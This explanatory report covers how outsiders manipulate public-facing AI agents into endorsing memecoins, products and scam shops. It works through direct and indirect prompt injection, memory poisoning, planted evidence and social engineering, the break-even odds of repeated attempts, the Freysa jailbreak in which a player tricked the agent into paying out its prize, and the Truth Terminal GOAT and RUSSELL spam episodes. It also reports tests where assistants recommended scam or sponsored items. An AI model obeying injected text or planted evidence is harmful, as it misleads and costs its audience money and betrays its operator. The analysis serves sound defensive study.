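# How outsiders manipulate public-facing AI agents into endorsing products, tokens and claims for profit

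## What outsiders gain when an AI agent endorses something

Some AI systems reach large audiences by running social media accounts, answering questions in public threads or telling shoppers what to buy, and many readers act on what they read. Someone who holds a cryptocurrency token, sells water filters or runs a fake shop can therefore earn money from such a system's endorsement, and may try to get one without asking the company that runs the system.

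Each of these systems runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what text comes next. This model is the *backend*. The *harness* is the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools, memory and permissions, and the two together make an *agent*. A *public-facing agent* is one whose posts, replies or recommendations reach many people who did not build it. Its *operator* is the person or company that runs it and is responsible for its accounts and tools. An *outsider* is anyone who influences it without the operator's authority, whether through replies, web pages, links, gifts or messages. The outsider wants an *endorsement*, a statement by the agent that its audience can take as support for an asset, a product, a link or a claim. An agent that lists a shop among the places to buy shoes has endorsed it, even without praising it.

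### Three types of agent

The most visible type is an account that posts to followers, such as Truth Terminal, an X (formerly Twitter) account that became famous in 2024 for promoting a token called GOAT. One sentence from such an account can reach all its followers, and traders who watch the account can act on it within minutes.

An assistant that replies in public threads works differently because a user has to summon it. On X, users do this by tagging xAI's assistant Grok under any post. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 such exchanges from March to May 2025, the first months of the feature. Four in five prompts were replies within an existing thread, and 54.4% asked for information or a fact-check. People use Grok as a kind of referee, so its verdict is useful to anyone promoting a claim. But the median reply in their data got only 44 impressions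 (appearances on someone's screen) and no likes or reposts. In a second large dataset, *@GrokSet* (2026), Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer direct replies than users' posts, after an adjustment for differences between conversations. An outsider who wants to reach many people through this type of agent probably needs the rare reply that spreads, or a screenshot to post elsewhere.

Search assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity recommend things privately, to one person at a time, but they reach a very large number of people. ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays OpenAI's figures by way of Bloomberg. Only some of those people ask what to buy, and it is much less certain how far the answers sway them. Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss shoppers trust chatbots. Should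 they?*, repeats a claim that chatbots influence purchases three times more than Google does. That figure is weak evidence, but it is the kind that gets a merchant's attention. Because the recommendations are private, no bystander can object when an assistant names a bad shop, as one could under a public post.

Some agents can also spend money. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for agents in commerce, grades them from advisory agents, which only recommend, to fully autonomous ones, which control funds and trade without a human approving each transaction. An outsider can try to steal directly from an agent that controls funds. An advisory agent has no money to steal, but its audience does, and an outsider can use the agent's endorsement to get it.

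### How outside text reaches the model

Suppose an agent called Fern runs a hiking account with 200,000 followers, answers their questions and searches the web before recommending gear. For each answer, the harness assembles one long text from the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, notes saved in Fern's memory, the follower's question and the contents of the pages the search returned. If another company's bot has posted in the thread, its posts are included too. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes the same kind of assembly in commercial systems, and adds product reviews, seller listings, comment fields and advertisements to the list of things that agents read. The operator may have written one page of the text Fern reads, and strangers wrote most of the rest.

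The model cannot reliably separate the operator's page from strangers' pages. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by comparing language models with databases. For years attackers typed database commands into web forms, and careless software ran them. The solution was to pass the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database engine never treats the input as a command. A language model does not allow this separation. The developer may think of some text as commands and some as material to read, but the model receives it all as one sequence of tokens (here meaning fragments of words, not cryptocurrency) and predicts the next one.

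The telephone network once had the same weakness. Security writer Bruce Schneier recalls in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) that control signals used to travel on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. In the 1980s, a redesigned system fixed this by putting the signals on a separate channel.

Developers label the parts of a prompt and train models to rank the operator's text above everything else. This helps, but it doesn't give the operator's text a separate channel, and OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it acts with somebody's authority, in Fern's case the trust of 200,000 hikers, and other people can talk it into using that authority for them.

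### Orders, planted evidence and social engineering

Say a seller wants Fern to recommend a water filter that has never passed a laboratory test.

The crudest method is for the seller to reply to one of Fern's posts with a message, written like an operator's instruction, that tells Fern to name the filter as the best on the market. If Fern complies, this is *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys an outsider's text as an instruction. It is *direct* because the seller typed the text to the agent. The seller could instead put the same order on the filter's product page, in text that browsers do not display. When a follower asks about filters weeks later, Fern's search fetches the page, including the hidden order. This is *indirect* prompt injection, and neither the follower nor the operator is likely to notice it.

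Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) mention the distinction only in a footnote in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, but it blurs for public-facing agents. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. In the replies to a public post, however, the user may well be the attacker, and everyone reading the thread stands to lose.

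If the harness saves the seller's instruction or a false claim about the filter in Fern's memory, it will also shape answers in later conversations, perhaps with people who never saw the seller's message. This is called *memory poisoning*, and field surveys have found businesses attempting it for promotion.

The seller doesn't need to give Fern an order if they can change what Fern reads about the filter. They might set up a site that looks like a testing laboratory, a review that cites the laboratory, and a forum thread in which several invented hikers agree. Fern searches, compares the sources and recommends the filter, much as a fairly careful person might. This is *planted evidence*: false or slanted material that gives the agent no orders but leads it to the outsider's conclusion. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested an attacker who can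 do little more than publish pages. The attacker has no access to the agent's instructions or memory, cannot alter the search engine's ranking algorithm, and does not control established sites such as Wikipedia. They point out that a model may reject an injected order and still use fabricated evidence in its answer. A good record against injection therefore does not show that an agent is hard to mislead.

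*Social engineering* means the methods that con artists use on people, such as a false identity, urgency or an appeal to duty. The seller now writes to Fern as a new colleague of the operator, mentions a review they supposedly agreed on last week, and asks for the post before the weekend. The message contains both an order and a false fact, so the categories overlap. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. One example from 2025, an email disguised as routine staff business, worked in half of the tests against ChatGPT. It was aimed at personal data, but the same technique can be used to seek endorsements. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker whom outsiders constantly try to mislead, and concedes that filters on incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks,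 because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie.

### How an endorsement becomes money

Token holders can profit fastest. A *memecoin* is a cryptocurrency token with no business behind it, whose price depends on attention. In February 2025, staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator, said a memecoin's promoter wants to attract "an enthusiastic online community" to buy and trade it (quoted in Kimpel, *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Meme Coins*). An agent with followers can supply that community. The holder buys the token while it is cheap, gets the agent to mention it, and sells to people who buy after the mention.

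This is a version of the *pump-and-dump* scheme, which is much older than cryptocurrency. Venable's *CFTC Issues Pump-and-Dump Virtual Currency and Token Customer Protection Advisory* (2018), a law firm's summary of a warning from the US derivatives regulator (CFTC), describes how the scheme worked with penny stocks. Promoters talked up a small company with false promises of a breakthrough and sold their shares once the price had risen. The price then crashed, leaving other investors with nearly worthless stock. The CFTC's own *Customer Advisory* advises against buying tokens because of social media tips or sudden price spikes, both of which an agent's endorsement can produce.

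A token's *market capitalisation*, its last price times its supply, is a poor measure of what an outsider earned and makes it easy to overstate the size of such an episode. If there are a billion tokens and the last sale was at five cents, the market capitalisation is $50 million. But if buyers are ready to spend only $300,000 in total, the holders together cannot take out more than that.

Merchants profit from an agent's endorsement through ordinary sales. A search page shows a list of links that a shopper can scroll through, but an assistant's answer cites only a few documents. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* that being among those few largely determines whether a page is visible at all, which creates a strong incentive to optimise for inclusion. A merchant can also gain by pushing a rival out. Rijo describes experiments on shopping agents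 in which a competing seller lost out but the shopper still received an acceptable recommendation, and so had no particular reason to notice.

Affiliate marketers take a commission when a buyer follows their link. Agencies charge clients for *generative engine optimization* (GEO), which means writing or placing web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it. An agency may collect its fee whether or not any agent changes its answer, so a busy market in these services is weak evidence that they work.

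Scammers want the customer's payment or card details. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test in which the firm Podqi asked three assistants about some 151 brands. Risky sites, which imitated real retailers, revived the sites of defunct ones or sold knock-offs, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and 9% warned against it. The figures come from one company's test and show only that fake shops obtain endorsements. Some owners may have copied a retailer's site to fool people and fooled the assistants unintentionally.

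### Advertising, honest persuasion and the grey area

Advertising that the operator sells is a separate matter, though it can be just as bad for the audience. It is now moving into ChatGPT and Gemini, according to The Conversation's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026). In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models in situations where the company's interests conflict with the user's, and found that Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product at almost twice the price 83% of the time. But an operator that sells influence over its agent has authorised that influence and is responsible for it, so the problem is a conflict of interest rather than manipulation by an outsider.

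The distinction between outsiders and paying advertisers is not perfectly clear. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians, in which a clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. An advertiser who buys a labelled slot can therefore also get a changed recommendation, which the operator may never have meant to sell. An advertiser who hides instructions to the model inside the advertisement counts as an outsider, despite having paid for the slot.

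Honest persuasion also falls outside the subject. If the water filter had passed its test and the maker had sent Fern the genuine report under the company's own name, Fern's recommendation would earn the maker money without any manipulation. The maker seeks a profit in both cases, but the subject covers only influence that the operator did not authorise and that uses false or disguised material.

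Search optimisation is hard to place on either side of that line. Site owners have tuned their pages for search engines for decades, and GEO continues the practice. Adding statistics and citations to a page can make a model more likely to cite it, even if every statement on the page stays true. Li and colleagues write that optimisation and manipulation "differ in intent rather than mechanism", and readers can't tell the intent from the text, because the features that attract the model are also features of good pages. Their experiments nevertheless count the rewritten pages as attacks, which seems reasonable for a search company that wants its sources to be chosen for their substance. But a high *attack success rate*, normally the share of test cases in which the agent gives the endorsement the attacker wanted, has to be interpreted with care, because the "attack" may be a forged laboratory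 or a well-edited page of true statements.

Four kinds of evidence bear on how well this manipulation works. Theory predicts when it would be profitable, given assumed costs and odds of success. Case reports can establish that a particular agent endorsed a particular thing, but often not who caused it or what they earned. Field surveys count attempts, many of which may have failed. Experiments measure success directly, but under conditions the researchers choose. Chen and colleagues, for instance, assume that the attacker's page already appears in the search results, but getting it there may be much of the work outside the laboratory.

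## When manipulating an agent pays: costs, odds and returns

An outsider who tries to manipulate an agent is placing a bet. Let *q* be the chance that one attempt works, *c* its cost, *n* the number of attempts and *G* the gain from an endorsement. Assume for now that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance that all of them fail is then (1 − q)ⁿ. If the outsider makes all *n* attempts and a second success adds nothing, the expected profit is

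(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) × G − n × c

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (q), a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, so at least one succeeds about 63% of the time. If the endorsement is worth $10,000 and each attempt costs a dollar of somebody's time, one attempt has an expected profit of $99, and a hundred have an expected profit of about $6,240. Each further attempt adds less, because it matters only if all the earlier ones failed. After roughly 460 attempts, another one costs more than its expected return.

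An outsider who stops at the first success saves the cost of the remaining attempts. The bet then pays if the endorsement's value, G, exceeds c/q, the average cost of one success. At one cent per attempt, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of success is enough if the endorsement is worth more than $100. A reply on social media costs about that much, so a low success rate protects an agent less than one might think.

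### Why repeated attempts do worse than the formula

The assumption that repeated attempts are independent is weak. An operator who notices the first attempt can block the sender or patch the agent. A hundred copies of one message sent to the same model are also closer to one independent attempt than to a hundred.

Benchmarks show the shortfall even when nobody patches anything. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan, and *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results for newer models. The last column below applies the formula to each model's one-attempt rate.

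| Model | Attempts allowed | Success on one attempt | Success within the allowance | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |

One likely reason is that an average success rate hides large differences between situations. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time in half of the situations and never in the rest. The average is still 1%, but a hundred attempts in a randomly chosen situation have only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, because repetition doesn't help where the attack never works.

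Attackers also differ in how many attempts they need. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which teams tried to get injected text past the defences of an email assistant. Excluding teams that never succeeded, the average number of submissions before the first success was 89 against a text classifier and 506 against a language model acting as judge. If every submission had had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would have been about as large as the average. Against the classifier it was 426, nearly five times the average, so a few teams must have needed thousands of submissions while many needed far fewer than 89.

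The formula can also be wrong in the other direction, because an attacker who learns from each refusal may have better odds on the twentieth try than on the first.

### The Freysa game: how many attempts people will buy

Freysa, a game launched in November 2024, provides a rare record of how many times people tried to manipulate an AI agent and what they paid per attempt. Its developers gave the agent control of a cryptocurrency prize, told it never to release the money, and charged players for each message they sent to get it released. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), 195 players made 482 attempts before one of them won $47,316.05. The first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78% more, and 70% of the fees went into the prize. The Block is a cryptocurrency trade publication, but the software developer Simon Willison gives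 the same counts and a prize of about $45,000. He also found that anyone could read the agent's instructions and source code.

The winner persuaded the model that its function for releasing money was meant for receiving it, and then offered a $100 donation. The model called the function to accept the donation and paid out the whole prize.

Under the published fee schedule, 482 messages would cost about $53,000. The prize implies a total of about $63,000 if the pool started at $3,000, as SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa* reports. Players paid in ether, whose dollar price changes, which may explain part of the gap. By either estimate, the players together spent more than the winner received, although 15% of fees were returned to players, according to the agent's emailed answers to The Block, which its developers arranged.

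The last message cost $449.22, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. That was a little under 1% of the prize, so a player interested only in the money needed about a 1% chance of winning to justify sending it. The game produced one success in 482 messages, or 0.2%. Many players were probably overconfident or paying partly for fun. Some may have been betting on a rule that gave the last sender a larger share if time ran out.

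The cost had scared players away, so the developers cut the maximum fee from $4,500 to $20 for the second round. Players won that round too, for $12,920, and then a third for $20,843. The third round came closest to an endorsement, since the winner only had to get the agent to say "I love you".

People bought hundreds of attempts, at an average of more than $100 each, to win a prize of under $50,000. Someone who wants a social media agent to mention a token pays no such fee, so they can expect to make many more attempts for the same money.

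Manipulating an agent has become harder since then. In 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to try to extract secrets by email from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and Willison (2026) reports that all 6,000 attempts failed. That record would make a success rate above 0.05% unlikely if the attempts had been independent and equally good, but they were neither. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) considers one patient attacker with 20 back-and-forth emails more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once. Leaking a secret is also a more obvious violation than recommending a product, so an agent that never leaks secrets may still recommend a product when manipulated.

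### What one post from a trusted account is worth

The gain G is easiest to estimate from cases in which criminals posted through a trusted account without having to persuade anyone. In October 2024 hijackers took over the X account of Andy Ayrey, the creator of Truth Terminal. They didn't manipulate an AI agent, so the case only helps estimate what a post is worth. The hijackers bought 124.6 million units of a token called IB for $38,400, promoted it from Ayrey's account and reportedly made $602,500. These figures come from the cryptocurrency trade press.

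Now imagine an outsider who buys the same tokens for the same money, hopes to talk an agent into the same post, and loses the whole stake on failure. The bet breaks even when

q × $602,500 = (1 − q) × $38,400

which gives q = 6%. (If the $602,500 was the total from sales and not the profit, the answer is 6.4%.) An attacker who can recover half the stake by selling the tokens again needs only about 3%.

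The gain may be untypical. ZachXBT (2024), a pseudonymous investigator who follows stolen cryptocurrency through public transaction records, traced the proceeds of the Ayrey takeover in *ZachXBT's latest investigation*. According to the investigation, the hijackers controlled the account for several days, promoted six tokens and took $2.178 million in total, an average of $363,000 per token. Jones gives matching figures in *ZachXBT Connects Social Media Hacks to $3.5M Celebrity Meme Coin Scam*, but they come from the same investigator, so they are not independent confirmation.

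Another hijacker earned far less per account. According to ForkLog, another trade outlet, ZachXBT found that one attacker took about $500,000 in a month from more than 15 hijacked X accounts, an average of at most $33,000 each. With a $38,400 stake, an attacker gaining $33,000 would need a 54% success rate to break even. An attacker who expected so little would stake less, but the 6% rate still depends heavily on one lucrative case.

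Hijackers also have advantages that a manipulator lacks. They choose the wording, can post again, and commonly switch off replies so that nobody can warn the followers, according to The Block's *String of X hijacks continues* (2025). A manipulator may get one lukewarm sentence from the agent, with objections in the replies. The hijackers' main disadvantage is that the owner wants the account back. Litecoin, whose account had 1.1 million followers, said it deleted the hijackers' posts within seconds. An agent's operator may take longer to notice a manipulated post, because the agent itself posted it and there was no break-in to detect.

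Some schemes require no money up front. In 2023 a hijacker used the X account of Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, to post a link that emptied the crypto wallets people connected to it. Fortune (2023) reports that the hijacker took about $690,000, an estimate also from ZachXBT. An outsider who tried to get an agent to post such a link would have no tokens to lose if the attempt failed, so the chance of success needed to break even would be close to zero.

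### Why market capitalisation overstates the gain

News stories about memecoins tend to report a much larger number, the token's market capitalisation. In October 2024 a viral post said that Truth Terminal, an AI, was on its way to becoming a millionaire, and put the market capitalisation of its token, GOAT, at $150 million. Steve Newman wrote on his blog Am I Stronger Yet that such a figure is "often more or less a fiction", since anyone could issue 150,000,001 coins, sell one to a friend for a dollar and own $150 million on paper. The wallet associated with Truth Terminal held about $300,000 of GOAT, and Newman's source traced its holdings to gifts of tokens.

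The arithmetic is similar, though less extreme, for tokens that people really trade. People trade many memecoins with a program that holds a pool of tokens and money and sets the price by formula. In one common design, the number of tokens in the pool times the amount of money stays constant, so each purchase raises the price and each sale lowers it.

If a token has a supply of one billion and its pool holds 10 million tokens and $100,000, the price is one cent and the market capitalisation is $10 million. An outsider spends $10,000 and receives about 909,000 tokens. An agent then mentions the token, and its followers spend $50,000 on it. The price rises to 2.56 cents, and the market capitalisation grows by $15.6 million to $25.6 million. The outsider then sells everything for about $20,300 before fees. The profit of $10,300 is less than a thousandth of the growth in market capitalisation.

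If the mention never comes and nobody else trades, the outsider can sell the tokens back for the original $10,000 minus fees. A failed attempt need not cost the whole stake, so the 6% break-even chance for IB is probably too high. Selling is riskier in real markets than in this example. *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pumpfun Meme Coins* (2026), a study of tokens from the launch platform Pump.fun, cautions that a price seen at one moment may not be available a few seconds later.

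ZachXBT's own windfall also yielded far less cash than its value on paper. Jakobson reports in *Crypto Sleuth ZachXBT Cashes Out $4M from Memecoin* that an unknown developer created a token in his honour and sent him half the supply. The token's market capitalisation reached about $88 million, which made the gift worth $44 million on paper. He took out about $3.8 million, and the market capitalisation dropped to about $5 million.

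The largest reported token values are the least reliable. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (Mongardini and Mei, 2025) collected data on 34,988 memecoins in October 2024. Of the 47 with a market capitalisation above $1 billion, more than half had less than $1,000 available for trading. The study also followed prices for three months and found signs of manipulation, such as people trading with themselves, in 82.6% of the 707 tokens whose price more than doubled. A price jump after an agent's post is therefore poor evidence of what the post was worth, because the token's promoters may have been pushing the price up at the same time.

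### The trader needs one post and the merchant needs a steady bias

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) models the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. A token trader can reach all the victims with one post, while a merchant reaches them one private answer at a time.

Suppose search assistants answer 500,000 questions a month about water filters, and a seller's planted pages raise the share of answers recommending its filter from 5% to 6%. The seller gets 5,000 extra recommendations a month. If 2% of them lead to a purchase and each sale earns $40, the seller gains $4,000 a month. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a bias too small for any shopper to notice can cover the cost of a few web pages.

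The trader can accept a low chance of success, and can accept being caught as long as the sale has already gone through. The merchant earns money only while the bias lasts, and a model update, a change in search rankings or pages planted by a rival could end it. Blocking a manipulator after the first success therefore hurts the merchant much more than the trader.

On the other hand, the merchant's success is hard to detect. An operator would have to sample roughly 8,000 answers before the change and 8,000 after it to reliably distinguish a rise from 5% to 6% from chance variation. The merchant has the same difficulty telling whether the planted pages work.

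### Publishing a few pages is cheaper than checking every query

Chen and colleagues planted one to three pages among a search agent's ten results. The attack's success rate ranged from zero to 31.4% depending on the backend, and it rose when they added pages from different sources but not when they repeated the same source. A few varied pages may therefore be enough, and the attacker pays for them once. The operator doesn't know which queries will return those pages, so it has to consider every query. If an extra check costs a tenth of a cent, checking 100 million answers a month costs $100,000.

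*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), an experiment on AI agents that trade shares, estimates that writing a false news item with a language model costs less than a cent, and that each additional agent that reads it costs the attacker nothing. In the simulation, a successful item led an agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power in the direction the attacker wanted.

Defenders also have to deal with false alarms. When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent tone from one fabricated report, its success rate fell from 100% to zero. Genuine breaking news has the same features, so a filter that blocked reports with them would also block true ones. Even a defence that never fails costs money. The 6,000 emails that failed to fool Irarrázaval's assistant used up $500 of model time, about eight cents each, and Google suspended the assistant's account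 because of the volume.

The asymmetry is smaller than these figures suggest, because a profitable attack requires more than cheap publishing. Wang and Saxena estimate that trading ahead of the deceived agents earns about $10 per agent, and only for someone with capital and access to a broker. When they reused items written for one company against another, the items worked only 7% of the time, so an attacker has to tailor each one. Someone who plants web pages also has to get them into the search results.

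Defenders can also cut their costs by checking a page once and reusing the result for every query that retrieves it, and by saving expensive checks for questions where someone could profit from the answer. Charging for attempts, as Freysa's developers did, would raise the attacker's costs directly, but an account that charged people to reply would probably lose much of the audience that makes its endorsement valuable.

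## Case report: Truth Terminal and the GOAT memecoin

The best-known case of an agent endorsing a token began in October 2024, when somebody spent less than $2 to create a token called GOAT. Truth Terminal endorsed it about two hours after a stranger posted the link, and within a week GOAT's market capitalisation was $300 million. Most of the details come from the cryptocurrency trade press and from the bot's creator, Andy Ayrey, who held some of the tokens. Dated posts on X establish the order of events fairly well, but they are weaker evidence of why the price rose.

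### A joke religion and a bot trained on it

In March 2024 Ayrey, a New Zealander, launched a website called Infinite Backrooms, where two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus talked to each other endlessly. According to a profile in Pirate Wires, he had primed one copy with talk of consciousness and prompted the other to simulate a computer. About a third of the roughly 9,000 conversations drifted towards Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. One produced a joke religion about "goatse", an obscene image that people used for pranks in the early 2000s.

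This was less unusual than it sounds. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) analyses two long conversations with the same model and reports that modest coaxing steers it towards spiritual themes. One of the opening prompts also cast the model as the command line of an imaginary, all-powerful computer.

Ayrey wrote a paper about the joke religion and then trained another model, which became Truth Terminal. He wanted it to copy his conversational style, but a coding error filled the training data with moments when he had provoked Claude into refusing. Pirate Wires describes the result as a "teenage version of Andy" that was fond of the goatse religion.

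Sources disagree about which model Truth Terminal ran on. CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* calls it a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1, meaning that Ayrey trained the model further on his own material. Know Your Meme says it ran on Claude 3, probably because it confused the bot with the conversations that supplied its training data. Some earlier model must have written the first weeks of posts, because the bot's X account opened on 17 June 2024 and Meta didn't release Llama 3.1 until 23 July. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Agnew quotes Ayrey's estimate of "maybe 500 megabytes" of training data.

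In early July the bot began posting about goatse, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen started talking to it. Its posts asked for money for a computer, further training and "financial security". Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin. He later called the money an unconditional research grant and said he owned no GOAT, according to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*.

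In the same exchange, the bot proposed its own token, which only people who had interacted with it enough could buy. Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that users then began "farming" interactions with the account. Some of the audience therefore had a financial reason to talk to the bot three months before GOAT existed.

### 10 and 11 October 2024

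On 10 October the bot posted about "Goatseus Maximus", a new figure in its religion, and promised to keep writing about it until it existed. About an hour later a stranger replied with a link to a new token of that name on the launch platform Pump.fun. Two hours after that, Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the token. Twelve minutes later the bot posted, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana" (the blockchain on which the token trades).

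The bot had probably shown its approval of Goatseus Maximus before Ayrey asked his question, so the question matters less than it may seem. CoinDesk reproduces another post, dated 10 October, in which the bot called Goatseus Maximus "a great meme that i am happy to see take off". The endorsement is dated 11 October.

A language model continues the text in front of it. Truth Terminal's prompt contained its own promises about Goatseus Maximus, followed by replies announcing that they had come true, and its training had already inclined it towards the subject. An enthusiastic response was therefore likely without any hidden instruction. Whoever launched the token had based it on a subject the agent already wrote about, which is much easier than getting an agent to endorse an unrelated product.

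Traders who had bought GOAT then tagged the bot constantly. CoinDesk writes that the bot absorbed their posts into its training data, but more likely the harness just placed them in the prompt. Shanahan and Singler point out that chat models of that period did not learn from users in real time, and that a conversation's influence was confined, in the short term, to that conversation. Ayrey's own complaint also suggests a crowded prompt. "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", he wrote, adding that he would have to rethink how mentions worked. (A branch is one of the continuations that the model can produce from the same prompt.)

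The token also gave its holders a reason to spread the bot's posts. In a comment quoted by Blockworks, Ayrey wrote that the coin "creates an extra incentive to spread a meme far and wide". Holders shared the bot's posts, more people replied about GOAT, and the replies gave the bot more text about GOAT to continue from.

The original endorsement may not have resulted from manipulation. The operator himself asked for it, and the replies CoinDesk quotes contain no lie, although their writers may have had an undisclosed stake. The constant tagging afterwards is a better example of manipulation.

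### Gifts from rival token communities

Within days, holders of other tokens had sent hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of memecoins to the bot's wallet, hoping it would promote their tokens as it had promoted GOAT. When CoinDesk reported this, GOAT was still the only memecoin in the bot's posts, so the early gifts seem to have bought no endorsement.

Such gifts cost far less than their stated value. Someone who creates a token for $2 can give away a tenth of the supply before anybody else has bought any. If traders later push the price up, the gift becomes worth millions on paper. This happened with SCOOP, a token somebody created after traders found a text in which the bot had sketched a project and requested a share of the tokens. The creator sent the bot that share, which Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* valued at over $7 million one morning and $4.4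 million later the same day.

Giving tokens to an agent can bring the giver publicity that resembles an endorsement, even if the agent never posts about the token, because anyone can look up a wallet on the blockchain. Blockworks put the bot's largest holding in a headline. It isn't obvious how a gift would influence the bot itself. The wallet's contents reach the model only if somebody puts them into its prompt, and Ayrey controlled the wallet. Givers could mention their gift in replies, or hope that it would impress Ayrey.

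Pirate Wires credits this kind of visibility for the rise of Fartcoin, which reached a market capitalisation of $2.4 billion in January 2025. The gift was not the only cause, however. The bot's output had inspired Fartcoin, and The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) lists it among the tokens the bot endorsed.

Others tried threats. According to a Pirate Wires profile, the bot once posted about a token because an account had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. The story appears to come from Ayrey, and the profile doesn't include the token's name or any effect on its price.

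### The RUSSELL trade

The clearest manipulation involved a token called RUSSELL, which shared its name with a dog belonging to Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Protos' *Did ‘AI’ Truth Terminal just pump and dump a coin named $RUSSELL?* recounts that Armstrong had publicly offered the bot its own wallet. The bot replied that Armstrong should tell it about Russell first: "Specifically, what is Russell's species?" According to CoinDesk (2024), Ayrey confirmed that somebody had spammed the bot with the word "Russell", and the token briefly rallied.

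The post, dated 23 October, is a question about a dog and mentions no token. Traders still took it as support, which was enough to move the price. Some retellings date the episode to 21 October and describe the post as an endorsement.

Reports of how much the post raised RUSSELL's price range from 30% to 600%, the figure in Hoang's *Base Meme Coin Surges 600% After “Terminal of Truths” Mention* (2024). *Did Someone Bot an AI Bot?* (2024), by the blockchain analytics company Arkham, traces the trades of someone who bought $7,500 of RUSSELL two minutes before the post and sold over the next two hours for a profit of $20,000. The average selling price was therefore about 3.7 times the purchase price. This rules out a peak gain of only 30%, though 30% might be the gain that remained some hours later.

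This profit is a rare estimate of what an outsider can earn from a manipulated post. If a failed attempt would have lost the whole stake, the trader needed a 27% chance of success to break even. If the trader could have recovered half the stake, 16% would have been enough. Both figures are far above the 6% break-even chance calculated from the hijack of Ayrey's account, where the profit was much larger relative to the stake.

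The trader probably wasn't relying on such odds, though. Buying two minutes before the post suggests that they had sent the spam, had noticed it, or knew what the bot was about to post, although it could have been luck. The transaction record doesn't show which explanation is right. Hoang reports that measures to detect spam followed.

### What Ayrey decided

The Block says the bot can post "without human intervention", and the investors Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, call it an autonomous chatbot. Ayrey has described a larger role for himself. According to CoinDesk, he said in July 2024 that he approved posts before publication. In October he said he had deleted only two, both showing the original goatse picture, which suggests that some posts went out before he checked them. The Defiant's *Human-Like Typo by AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that he also insisted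 the bot "writes all of its own tweets" and that he put no messages into its prompts. He describes his role most specifically in Agnew's interview, where he says he selects branches and steers towards novelty.

These statements are consistent if the model writes the drafts and Ayrey chooses among them, at least for most posts. But choosing gives an operator a lot of power over what the agent endorses. Suppose one draft in twenty contains an endorsement. An operator who always publishes the first draft will publish an endorsement 5% of the time. One who reads twenty drafts will find at least one endorsement 64% of the time, and can publish it and truthfully say that the model wrote every word.

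An operator who chooses among the model's drafts can also keep endorsements out, but only while the model still produces drafts without them. When Ayrey complained that every branch was about coins, traders had apparently filled so much of the prompt that his only alternative was to post nothing. A reviewer can also miss an endorsement, as the RUSSELL token showed, because a question about a dog looks harmless to someone who doesn't know that a token has the same name.

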